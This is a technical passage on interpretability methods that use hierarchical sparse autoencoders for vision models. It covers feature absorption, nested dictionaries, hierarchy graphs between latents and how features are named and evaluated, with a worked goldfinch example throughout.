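$$\sum_{m\in M}\lVert x-\hat x_{1:m}\rVert^2+\alpha L_{\text{aux}},$$

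where $M$ is the list of dictionary sizes and $L_{\text{aux}}$ is a standard term that revives unused latents. In their main experiments, BatchTopK keeps the activations sparse. The first latents have to rebuild every input without help from later ones, so they should represent things that many inputs share.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only "bird" and the next adds a second latent. If "bird" is active on a goldfinch, the smallest dictionary leaves out $g$ and has an error of 1. If "bird" is inactive, it leaves out $b$ as well and has an error of 2. Over ten goldfinches, absorption adds 10 to the error. With the earlier penalty applied once, to the full dictionary, absorption would reduce the penalty by about $6\lambda$, so training would keep "bird" active on goldfinches for any $\lambda$ below about 1.7.

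Bussmann and colleagues tested a nested SAE on Gemma 2, with 65,536 latents in the full dictionary and 2,048 in the smallest. With 40 latents active on average, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary SAE needed three. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

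A latent belongs in the smallest dictionary if it removes a lot of error over the whole training set, so the order of the latents only roughly follows generality, and a common species could come before a rare superclass. In a collection made up mostly of goldfinches, the first latent would probably represent goldfinches. The order may also change between runs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

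### One dictionary with several budgets

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, also use the name Matryoshka, but they nest the number of active latents instead of the dictionaries. Every reconstruction can draw on the whole dictionary. If $\hat x_i$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ most active latents, the loss is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\lVert x-\hat x_i\rVert^2, \qquad k_i=2^i .$$

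The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or larger for the small budgets. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect small budgets to capture coarse concepts and larger ones to add detail.

The two-vector example casts doubt on this for the goldfinch. If a small budget leaves only one latent for the bird because the background takes up the rest, a latent along $b$ leaves an error of 1 on a goldfinch, while a latent along $b+g$ leaves none. Small budgets thus favour the most specific latent that fits, which encourages absorption, unlike nested dictionaries, which discourage it.

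Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their SAEs on CLIP's vectors for whole images and tested them on ImageNet. The version that favours small budgets lost 0.7% of the variance, with 83% of its latents inactive on an average image. A TopK SAE with a budget of 64 lost 17%, with 95% inactive, and one with a budget of 256 lost 1.1%, with 90% inactive. The new method therefore reconstructs the vectors very accurately, but it still uses hundreds of latents per image from a dictionary of several thousand. The researchers could identify and verify just over 120 concepts. Measures of accuracy and sparsity don't show whether the latents used first are more general than the rest.

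### Scoring latents by how alike their images are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested Bussmann and colleagues' nested dictionaries on CLIP. They wanted to know whether each latent represents a single concept, so they defined a *monosemanticity score* based on how similar its images are. Let $a_n$ be the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between DINOv2's vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The score is

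$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m},$$

the average similarity of all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the latent strongly.

To test the score against human judgement, crowd workers compared pairs of image sets and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score on 82.8% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 57% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100% for the largest differences.

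In CLIP's last layer, the best original neuron scored 0.01. With a dictionary no larger than the layer, the best latent scored 0.57 in a BatchTopK SAE and 0.82 in a nested one. With a dictionary 64 times that size, the best latent scored 1.00 in both. The nested SAEs explained about two or three percentage points less of the variance than the BatchTopK SAEs.

A high score doesn't mean that a latent is at the right level, however. Suppose two photographs of goldfinches have a similarity of 0.9, any other two birds 0.5, and any other pair of images 0.1. Latents that respond equally to everything they represent in the probing set would have these scores:

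| Latent | Images that activate it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| goldfinch | 10 | 0.90 |
| bird | 200 | 0.50 |
| yellow | 100 | 0.17 |

Each of the three latents represents exactly one thing, but "yellow" scores badly because DINOv2 represents goldfinches, lemons and taxis differently. The score is higher for narrow latents and can't distinguish a general latent from a polysemantic one, so larger dictionaries could get higher top scores just by splitting concepts more finely. A score of 1.00 requires images that DINOv2 represents almost identically.

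The scores of all latents together rose until the dictionary was four times as large as the layer, then fell, and the largest dictionaries scored lower overall than the smallest. Greater sparsity raised the scores but made the reconstruction worse. An SAE with one active latent per image explained 31% of the variance, compared with 75% for one with 50 active latents.

Pach and colleagues also report that increasing the activation of a latent for golden retrievers made a multimodal model mention dogs of any kind. They suggest that the language part of the model may not distinguish breeds well. Absorption could produce the same effect, because a "golden retriever" latent that had absorbed "dog" would also add the "dog" vector.

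### A sub-dictionary under each general latent

Nested dictionaries still produce a flat list of latents, with no record of which belongs under which. In the hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, Muchane and colleagues build the links into the network by giving each top-level latent a small dictionary of its own. The reconstruction is

$$\hat x=\sum_{j\in K}\big(z_j d_j+U_j\,\text{SAE}_j(V_j x)\big).$$

Here $K$ is the set of active top-level latents, and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the activation and dictionary vector of latent $j$. The matrix $V_j$ reduces the input to a short vector of four or eight numbers. A small SAE rebuilds that vector using only its single most active sub-latent, and $U_j$ maps the result back to full size. The main part of the loss is

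$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+0.1\,\lVert x-\hat x^{\text{top}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat x^{\text{top}}$ uses only the top-level latents. This second term encourages them to be informative on their own. Two smaller terms discourage overlap between top-level latents and unnecessary activation.

For a goldfinch, the top-level latent "bird" would supply $b$, and its sub-latent "goldfinch" would supply $g$. The sub-latent can't replace "bird", because it can only respond when "bird" is active. This doesn't fully prevent absorption, since a separate top-level latent could still represent the whole goldfinch and leave "bird" inactive. On the first-letter task in Gemma 2, the H-SAE showed less absorption than an ordinary SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger. It also reconstructed the vectors more accurately. Muchane and colleagues report no results for vision models.

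Their design suits a strict hierarchy better than the mixture of relations in a photograph. Each top-level latent can use only one sub-latent at a time, so "bird" could have "goldfinch" or "yellow bird" below it on a given patch, but not both. "Yellow" would need a top-level latent of its own. A sub-latent can also represent a part of something rather than a kind of it. For example, one top-level latent covers the Bay Area and has a sub-latent for Stanford. In a vision model, "breast" could similarly become a sub-latent of "bird".

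### Explaining what is left over

An ordinary encoder computes all the latents at once from the same patch vector. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one at a time. Their MP-SAE starts with the whole patch vector, minus a constant, as the residual $r$, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the product $d_i\cdot r$ for every dictionary vector and select the latent $j$ with the largest one.
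2. Set the contribution of latent $j$ to $d_j\cdot r$.
3. Add this contribution times $d_j$ to the reconstruction.
4. Subtract the same amount from $r$.

After each round, the residual is at right angles to the vector just selected, so the next latent has to capture something else. If the dictionary contains $b$ and $g$, the algorithm can select "bird" for the goldfinch, subtract $b$, then find "goldfinch" in what remains. There is also no penalty for using separate latents if the algorithm has enough rounds.

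But the algorithm doesn't prevent absorption if the dictionary already contains a latent along $b+g$. Its product with a goldfinch is 1.41, compared with 1 for "bird", so the algorithm would select it first, and that latent alone would reconstruct the goldfinch. The benefit therefore depends on the dictionary that training produces.

Costa and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed parents into children. Nested dictionaries avoided absorption but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations when siblings were no more than moderately similar, but did worse when they were very similar.

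On CLIP, DINOv2 and two other vision models, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Its dictionary vectors overlapped more than those of ordinary SAEs, but the ones it selected together overlapped less. A dictionary could contain both "bird" and "goldfinch" vectors without using both on the same patch. That pattern could come from either a well-ordered hierarchy or a "goldfinch" latent that replaces "bird". The tests on vision models don't include known parent and child concepts, so it's unclear which explanation is right. Costa and colleagues present MP-SAE as a way to study hierarchical structure rather than as a superior SAE, and they warn that it may work poorly for flat or categorical concepts.

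### Gaps inside a single bird

The heat map of a latent can also have holes within one object. For example, a "bird" latent might respond to a goldfinch's head and tail but not to some patches between them. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this problem to the usual loss, which treats every patch separately. If we shuffled the patches of an image along with their activations, the loss would stay the same, so training does not favour a latent that covers a region over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

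Real patches are not independent. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours predict its vector in DINOv2 better than the same number of random patches from the same image. Their Spatial-SAE therefore gives each patch two sets of activations, a smooth set $s_i$ that it should share with its neighbours and a local set $r_i$ for details such as edges and small objects. For all the patches of an image together, the loss is

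$$\tfrac12\lVert H-(S+R)D\rVert^2+\lambda_S\lVert S\rVert_1+\lambda_R\lVert R\rVert_1+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum w_{ij}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2+\kappa\lVert R\rVert^2-\sum w_{ij}\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2\Big].$$

$H$ contains the patch vectors, $D$ is the dictionary, and $S$ and $R$ are the two sets of activations. Both sums run over pairs of neighbouring patches, weighted by $w_{ij}$. The first sum penalises smooth activations that differ between neighbours. The last two terms penalise local activations unless they contrast with those nearby, and the constant $\kappa$ keeps their total from becoming negative.

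On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than the matching ordinary SAE in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, its latents matched visual concepts better and covered more coherent regions for all four types of SAE tested. Reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine spatial detail. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts don't depend on such detail, but this is less clear for small parts, since a goldfinch's eye or beak may fill only one patch.

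The spatial term penalises holes inside the bird, but it doesn't determine the feature's level of abstraction. Suppose the "bird" activation is 1 on all 49 patches of the goldfinch except one in the middle, where it is 0. With weights of 1 and four neighbours per patch, that hole adds $2\mu$ to the loss. But if a "goldfinch" latent replaces "bird" on all 49 patches, there is no hole. For each pair of neighbouring patches across the bird's edge, separate latents for $b$ and $g$ contribute $1^2+1^2=2$ to the first sum, and a single latent along $b+g$ also contributes $(\sqrt2)^2=2$. The spatial term is therefore the same for both, while the sparsity penalty is still lower for the single latent.

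## Linking, naming and testing features in a hierarchy

An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a flat list of latents, which may include "bird", "breast", "yellow" and "goldfinch" but doesn't show how they are related. Knowing the relations would help with labelling. If a latent is active only on patches where a "bird" latent is also active, it probably represents a kind of bird or a part of one, and "yellow" is unlikely to be the right label.

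### Links between latents

Wittenmayer and colleagues look for such relations after training. Their model, CFM, takes patch vectors from CLIP and smooths them so that patches showing similar things have similar vectors. It then learns its latents from about two billion of these patches, using nested dictionaries. For each pair of latents $i$ and $j$, the researchers compute

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{x\,:\; i \text{ and } j \text{ active}} f_j(x)}{\sum_{x\,:\; j \text{ active}} f_j(x)},$$

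where $x$ runs over patches. This is the share of latent $j$'s total activation that falls on patches where latent $i$ is also active. If the share is at least 0.75, $i$ becomes a parent of $j$. The researchers chose this threshold by eye, as the lowest value that avoided spurious children.

Suppose each of the 200 birds in the probing set covers 49 patches, ten of them on the breast if the breast is visible, and 30 of a goldfinch's patches are yellow. If every latent responds equally strongly to all the patches that fit its label, the shares are:

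| Possible parent | Possible child | Share | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | goldfinch | 490/490 = 1.00 | yes |
| bird | breast | 1,500/1,500 = 1.00 | yes |
| yellow | goldfinch | 300/490 = 0.61 | no |
| breast | goldfinch | 100/490 = 0.20 | no |
| breast | bird | 1,500/9,800 = 0.15 | no |
| goldfinch | bird | 490/9,800 = 0.05 | no |

Counting whole images instead of patches would make "yellow" and "breast" parents of "goldfinch", because every goldfinch photograph in the set contains both. Wittenmayer and colleagues give the similar example of a cow and the field it stands in. Using patches doesn't remove the problem entirely, because strong activations count for more. If the "goldfinch" latent responded three times as strongly to yellow patches as to the rest of the bird, the share for "yellow" would be $90/109 \approx 0.83$, and "yellow" would become a parent.

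Absorption causes the opposite error. If the "bird" latent stays inactive on goldfinches, its share is 0, so the graph has no link between "bird" and "goldfinch" even though the patch vectors contain both.

The graph also mixes kinds with parts. "Goldfinch" and "breast" each have a share of 1.00 with "bird", so both appear as its children. Similarly, "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" can both be children of "turtle". Other links in CFM are neither kind nor part relations. "Electricity" is a parent of "solar panel" and "charging", although their images have no visual pattern in common, and some children of "vintage lace" are linked to it by material. A latent can also have several parents. For example, "military vehicle" has the parents "motor car" and "military service".

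The area a latent covers might help to separate kinds from parts. The "goldfinch" latent in the example covers the whole bird, while "breast" covers about a fifth of it. But a latent that represents the species and responds only at the breast would look like a part.

### Naming a child with the help of its parents

A specific latent's own vector can lead to a bad name, as it did when CFM's latent for baked potatoes came out as "Inspiron". Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore add the parents' vectors before choosing a name:

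$$\text{name}_j = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos\Big(b + d_j + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{parents}(j)} d_i,\; T(v)\Big).$$

Here $T(v)$ is CLIP's text vector for the word $v$, $d_j$ is the latent's dictionary vector, and $b$ is the constant from the SAE.

For the goldfinch, imagine that the "bird" latent's vector and the "goldfinch" latent's vector both have length 1 and are at right angles, and ignore the constant. The second vector contains only what distinguishes goldfinches from other birds, which is largely their colour. Suppose the text vector for "bird" matches the "bird" latent's vector, the one for "goldfinch" lies halfway between the two latents' vectors, and the one for "lemon" has a cosine of 0.8 with the "goldfinch" latent's vector and 0 with the other. The candidate names then score as follows:

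| Vector used for naming | "goldfinch" | "lemon" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent's own vector | 0.71 | **0.80** | 0 |
| Plus one parent, "bird" | **1.00** | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Plus three parents that all point the same way as "bird" | 0.89 | 0.25 | **0.95** |

One parent corrects the name from "lemon" to "goldfinch", but three overlapping parents would change it to "bird". CFM's actual formula reduces this risk by multiplying each parent's vector by its share $C_{ij}$ and by its average activation on the child's 30 strongest patches. Parents that jointly reconstruct a bird would each have a lower activation and so count for less. In CFM's graph for "sun lounger", the links make sense, but several descendants still have overly broad names. Wittenmayer and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the vocabulary or to CLIP's poor matching of text and images for such specific concepts.

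They also found that the usual sentence for turning a word into a text vector, such as "a photo of a …", favours nouns. This bias alone could easily cause a latent that detects yellow to be called "lemon". CFM therefore tries each word in sentences for nouns, verbs and adjectives, including "something that is …", and keeps the best match.

A language model judged whether the names of the ten most active concepts in a photograph fitted anything in it. CFM's names fitted 42.8 percentage points more often than randomly drawn ones. The difference was 26.2 points for the SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues and 20.4 for the method of *Discover-then-Name*. This test can't detect a name that is too broad, because "bird" fits every photograph of a goldfinch.

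### Do people agree with the links?

In Wittenmayer and colleagues' user study, crowd workers saw the three top-activating images of each latent in a pair and rated how related the two were on a five-point scale. The study included 990 pairs linked in the graph and 110 random unlinked pairs. Workers rated most linked pairs "mostly" or "fully" related. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a random pair more than 3 points. This removed careless raters but also people who are generous about what counts as related, so the remaining ratings may be stricter than an ordinary group's.

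The workers did not say which latent in a pair was more general. To test the direction of the links, Wittenmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the five top-activating images of each latent for 1,000 links. GPT-5.5 identified a consistent concept in both latents for 727 links, and a clear parent and child for 376 of these. Its choice of parent matched the parent in the graph in 300 of the 376 cases (79.79%), which is much better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. This figure excludes the other 351 of the 727 links, for which GPT-5.5 identified no clear direction.

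Some of those links may still be correct. A "bird" latent that responds most strongly to goldfinches has the same top-activating images as a "goldfinch" latent, so neither a person nor a model could identify the parent from those images. The graph is better evidence in such cases because it is based on all the patches on which the latents are active.

### Starting from an existing taxonomy

A researcher can also take a hierarchy from elsewhere and look for it in the model's vectors. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal do this in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* with a method called HCEP. They use the WordNet hierarchy for ImageNet and a taxonomy written by a language model for CIFAR-100. Each class vector is the average CLIP vector of the class's images, and each superclass vector is the average of its children's vectors. The dictionary contains the difference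 between each class or superclass vector and its parent's vector.

If $a$ stands for these average vectors, HCEP would describe a photograph of a goldfinch as

$$x \approx \alpha_1 a_{\text{animal}} + \alpha_2 (a_{\text{bird}} - a_{\text{animal}}) + \alpha_3 (a_{\text{finch}} - a_{\text{bird}}) + \alpha_4 (a_{\text{goldfinch}} - a_{\text{finch}}).$$

When all four coefficients are 1, everything except $a_{\text{goldfinch}}$ cancels out.

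HCEP assumes that the concepts in an image form a single path from the top of the taxonomy to one of its lowest classes. It finds the path with a form of matching pursuit that selects each concept from the children of the previous one. Ordinary matching pursuit lacks this restriction and might select both "animal" and "vehicle" for one image. Because an early selection can be wrong, HCEP keeps several candidate paths, up to 32 in the ImageNet experiments, and returns the one that best reconstructs the image's vector.

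On ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, HCEP's concepts matched the taxonomy better than those of the other interpretable methods compared, including ordinary matching pursuit and a concept bottleneck model. Its classification accuracy was competitive, and it was the most accurate of the interpretable methods when there were only a few training images per class. Part of the improvement in concepts follows from the assumption, because a path that ends at the right class also includes the right superclasses.

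The assumption also limits what HCEP can find. "Yellow" is not a category in a taxonomy of animals, and if the taxonomy contained only birds, HCEP would have to assign a lemon to a species of bird. The differences between categories can still contain colour. To interpret the difference between "polar bear" and "bear", Nguyen and colleagues searched a large pool of text descriptions for the closest matches. All ten mentioned white, including "white plumage in winter season" and "white cue ball". GPT-5 then summarised them as "thick matte white fur blending with snow", but it had been told which two animals it was describing. The vector may represent little more than whiteness, and the difference between "finch" and "goldfinch" could similarly be mostly yellow.

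Nguyen and colleagues also report that the differences between children's and parents' vectors in CLIP are nearly at right angles to the parents' vectors, as Park and colleagues' geometry predicts. Nguyen and colleagues' averaging alone produces some of this effect. If a parent's vector is the mean of its children's vectors, the differences add up to zero, so their dot products with the parent's vector must average zero. The difference for any one child could still be far from a right angle, so the result is evidence for the geometry, but weaker evidence than it appears.

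### Comparing learned latents with a taxonomy

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) use the taxonomy only to check latents that an SAE has already learned. They train a separate SAE on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. For each latent, they list the ImageNet classes that activate it and find the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. The latent's *coverage* is the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activate it.

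At layer 24, most latents were active either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. One exception was active on seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119, so the smallest category containing all seven must have about 59 classes and is presumably "bird" itself. Ninety latents at layer 36 were active on every class in a category of two or more classes, including whales, woodwind instruments and warships. DINOv2 learns without captions or class names, so it must have grouped these classes by what their images have in common.

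A small mistake can greatly reduce a latent's coverage. A latent that responded to all 59 birds and to lemons would need a category broad enough to include both. If that category contained all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the latent's coverage would be 0.06 instead of 1. A perfect detector of yellow would also have low coverage, since WordNet has no category for goldfinches, lemons and taxis. Olson and colleagues therefore recommend reading coverage together with the category's height in the hierarchy, but neither number can show that a latent detects a colour or a body part.

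Pach and colleagues tested whether nested dictionaries reproduce the levels of biological classification. They trained one on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, sizing its five groups of latents to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most strongly and measured how far down the taxonomic tree the species in each pair of images separate. The average depths for the five groups were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later groups are more specific on the whole, but the first is more specific than the second, and the averages span little more than one level. Using only the top-activating images may contribute to this, because a "bird" latent that responds most strongly to finches would count as a "finch" latent.

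*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) presents Multi-Level Concept Splitting, a method that needs labels only for the top of the hierarchy. The first step is to train a classifier that predicts labelled concepts such as "contains fruit" and represents each concept by a vector. A hierarchical SAE then divides these vectors into more specific concepts, such as "apple", and divides those again, for example into "red apple". As in the H-SAE, a lower latent can be active only when its parent is. Such a hierarchy could place "yellow bird" below "bird", which a taxonomy of species cannot do.

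Hill and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated kitchen scenes in which the ingredients and their varieties are known. The average AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. On CUB, where they evaluated only one discovered level, it was 0.84. These averages cover only successful matches, because they left out any discovered concept that didn't match an entry in a prepared list with an AUC above 0.7. AUC also penalises overly broad concepts very little, so the scores don't show that the method separated "red apple" cleanly from "apple".

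### What a good hierarchy should satisfy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, by Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, compares hierarchies from different SAEs without relying on a taxonomy. It sets out seven requirements and a way to measure each:

| Requirement | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Each latent represents an understandable concept | Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score |
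| A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child has the higher monosemanticity score |
| Children of one parent resemble each other | Similarity of the average vectors of their top 20 images |
| An active child comes with an active parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| The parent responds at least as strongly as the child | How often this holds when both are active |
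| An active parent usually comes with an active child | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Parent and children respond more strongly together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child |

The last three requirements should hold in general rather than for every image. For example, a model can reasonably be more certain that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken.

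Grandien and colleagues tested six types of SAE: an ordinary TopK SAE, nested dictionaries, nested budgets, H-SAE, MP-SAE, and EWG-SAE, which divides the latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. They trained each on vectors from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the graphs and another 500,000 to evaluate them. For Gemma-4, where every patch has its own vector, they used 50,000 images to build the graphs and 70,000 to evaluate them.

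H-SAE has a fixed hierarchy. For the other SAEs, Grandien and colleagues built the graph with Wittenmayer and colleagues' rule, but raised the threshold to 0.9. They then removed small isolated groups, latents with very many children, and links that a longer path already implies. For instance, if "bird" links to "finch" and "finch" links to "goldfinch", a direct link from "bird" to "goldfinch" is unnecessary.

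### Mostly two levels

For CLIP, the graphs had the following sizes, averaged over three training runs. Each dictionary has about 6,140 latents.

| SAE | Latents in the graph | Latents below the second level |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Nested budgets | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary TopK SAE did better than one might expect. About a third of its latents fitted into a graph in which children were usually more specific than their parents and resembled their siblings. But parents were often active when none of their children were, and the activation strengths of parents and children matched poorly. Nested dictionaries improved the agreement between activations, but their latents were mostly general, and children were not clearly more specific than their parents.

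Only nested budgets, the design of Zaigrajew and colleagues, produced many latents below the second level. This is surprising, because a small budget should favour a single "goldfinch" latent over separate latents for "bird" and "goldfinch". The reason may be that the budgets in this experiment ranged from 64 active latents to all 6,144, so most left plenty of room for parent and child latents to be active together.

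Latents on the second level were clearly more specific than those on the first, but specificity changed little below that. Many siblings were also near-duplicates. About 1,700 latents had an IoU above 0.5 with their most similar sibling, meaning the two were active on largely the same images. If a dictionary contains several versions of "goldfinch" that differ slightly in how often they respond, the linking rule can place one below another, adding depth without any difference in meaning.

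H-SAE has the opposite problem. Its hierarchy guarantees that children are active only together with their parents, but it scored near 0 on the test of whether children are more specific than their parents, where a random order would score 0.5. In one example, the parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection to either. Grandien and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to incoherent children, whose top-activating images had nothing obvious in common. *Tree SAE* (2026), which also learns parents and children during training, reports that siblings are active together less than 3.0% of the time, but incoherent children could also have low overlap.

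Costa and colleagues' experiments left open whether MP-SAE represents a goldfinch by selecting a "bird" latent and then adding one for what distinguishes goldfinches. If it did, the two latents would be active together and the rule would link them. MP-SAE's graph is empty, which suggests that specific latents usually replace general ones instead. This doesn't show that CLIP's vectors lack a hierarchy, since MP-SAE reconstructed them more accurately than any of the other SAEs.

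The results were similar for all three models, although the graphs for DINOv2 were smaller. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulties come from how SAEs are trained rather than from the vectors they are trained on.

### Soft absorption

In the usual form of absorption, the "bird" latent does not activate on an image of a goldfinch. Grandien and colleagues describe a *soft* form, in which the parent latent stays active but responds more weakly as the child latent responds more strongly.

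Suppose the "goldfinch" latent's vector has taken over half of the "bird" vector. Every photograph of a goldfinch contains one unit of "bird" and an amount $t$ of what distinguishes goldfinches, which is larger when these marks are easier to see. The "bird" latent then only needs an activation of $1 - t/2$, because the "goldfinch" latent supplies the rest:

| Photograph | $t$ | "bird" latent | "goldfinch" latent |
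|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden goldfinch | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Goldfinch in full view | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Close-up in good light | 1.2 | 0.40 | 1.34 |

The parent is active in all three photographs, so the pair satisfies the linking rule. But the parent is stronger than the child in only one of them, and the rank correlation is −1. Someone who used the "bird" latent with a threshold of 0.5 would find the hidden goldfinch and miss the close-up. Goldfinches would also rank low among the images that activate "bird", so a person labelling the latent might never see one.

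A penalty on total activation encourages an SAE to do this, since the totals in the table are lower than the $1+t$ that two separate latents would need. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but something similar may happen if "bird" is sometimes not among the top $k$ latents. Reconstruction then improves if the "goldfinch" latent contains part of the "bird" vector. When both latents are active, "bird" has to respond more weakly to avoid supplying that part twice.

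Every SAE that Grandien and colleagues tested had many parent features whose activation fell as their children's rose, a pattern called soft absorption. The pattern isn't universal, since the average correlation between parents and children was above zero in every SAE. Nested dictionaries and nested budgets reduce ordinary absorption but don't remove the soft form. Grandien and colleagues suggest accepting less sparse SAEs in return for more consistent hierarchies.

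### Birds with angels, and two kinds of pool

One graph from the SAE with nested budgets has a parent called "birds". The features below it cover various types of bird, including chickens, which divide further into roosters, hens and eggs. They also include angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. The parent's response to angels is an error if it represents birds, but correct if it represents feathered wings, in which case the label is too narrow. As with the choice between "yellow bird" and "yellow bird or close-up lemon", the graph can't show which interpretation is right.

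A parent called "pool" in another graph includes swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A billiard table doesn't look like a swimming pool, but CLIP learns from captions, and the word "pool" appears in captions of both. Learning from language can also help with hierarchies. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds that text encoders produce hierarchies closer to human taxonomies than image encoders do, although image encoders classify images more accurately.

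Other groups have no obvious basis. One parent, which an automatic method named "asheville", responded mainly to birds flying against an open sky, while its children included the moon and plants. The SAEs for CLIP use one vector for the whole image, so things that merely appear in the same photographs can end up linked. CFM guards against this by counting patches.

The measurements can miss such failures because they use similarity between image vectors instead of human judgement. A parent counts as more general than its child if its images are less alike, but the images of a polysemantic latent are also less alike. "Pool" would therefore pass as a general concept above "billiards", and "yellow" would pass above "goldfinch" even though it isn't a superclass. Checking that an active child has an active parent is also a weak test for most of these graphs, since the linking rule only creates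 links that largely meet this requirement.

To validate the measurements, Grandien and colleagues applied three of them to ImageNet's hierarchy, treating each class or superclass as a latent that responds to exactly the images that belong to it. The child was more specific than the parent in 94% of the links. This shows that a correct hierarchy scores high. The test included no incorrect hierarchies, so it doesn't show how often an incorrect parent like "pool" would score just as well.

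## Changing the image or the feature to separate the readings

Researchers find the links between latents by recording which ones are active together. They can also carry out an *intervention*, deliberately changing one thing to see what else changes. Changing the image shows what a feature responds to, while changing only the feature shows what the rest of the model uses it for. These can differ, as in the species classifier whose feature responded to lemons but helped tell yellow birds apart.

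### Six patches

Suppose a researcher measures the goldfinch feature on six patches and leaves each one in its own photograph, so that the patch vector can still draw on its surroundings. The first patch is a goldfinch's yellow breast and the second is the same breast after an image editor has turned it grey. The others are a canary's breast, a lemon, a sparrow's grey breast and a goldfinch's black wing. With 1 for active and 0 for inactive, ideal features would respond like this:

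| Reading | Goldfinch's breast | Same breast, grey | Canary's breast | Lemon | Sparrow's breast | Goldfinch's wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| breast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| goldfinch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bird | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow breast of a bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No two rows are the same, and the lemon, the sparrow and the wing would be enough to separate all five readings without any editing. The canary is still useful because it would reveal a sixth reading, "yellow breast of a goldfinch", which is active only on the first patch. The grey breast is useful because it differs so little from the original. A 0 on the sparrow could have many causes, since a sparrow differs from a goldfinch in species, shape and pose as well as colour.

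The wing also distinguishes a feature for "yellow bird" from one for "yellow breast", which the probing set could not do, because only the first should be active on a yellow bird's black wing.

A response of 0 to the grey breast is weaker evidence against "goldfinch" than it appears from the table, which lists the responses of an ideal goldfinch detector that still recognises the bird by its other markings. A real detector might rely on the yellow, and its responses would then be 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. "Goldfinch" would still be a reasonable label for a feature that detects goldfinches by their yellow.

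Real responses are usually graded. Suppose they are 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A feature that adds half a point for yellow and half a point for a breast would produce exactly these values. If a feature is inactive on the wing, which is neither yellow nor a breast, we can test for this by comparing the first patch with the sum of the grey breast and the lemon:

- If the first patch equals the sum, the two properties contribute separately.
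- If it is larger, the feature depends on the combination.
- If it is smaller, either property alone may be enough, as in a feature for "yellow or breast".

What the additive feature appears to represent also depends on the threshold for counting a patch as active. It looks like "yellow breast of a bird" at a threshold of 0.6 and "yellow or breast" at 0.4.

Responses of 1, 1, 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 1 would suggest a different mixture. The parent-plus-offset geometry predicts similar values for a direction along the whole "goldfinch" vector, which contains part of "bird".

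### Where the response comes from

A feature can be active on one patch because of something in another, as with the "Elsewhere" latents in DINOv2. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) gives the example of a CLIP latent it calls "Despair". In one image, this latent is most active on a patch of floor, but spilled pills and a frowning face together cause the activation.

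To find such causes, they work backwards from the activation through the network and score each image patch by its contribution. They then insert the patches into a blank image one at a time, highest score first. The activation recovers faster this way than when they start with the patches on which the latent was most active. A blank image with a few patches is an unusual input, but this is true for both orders.

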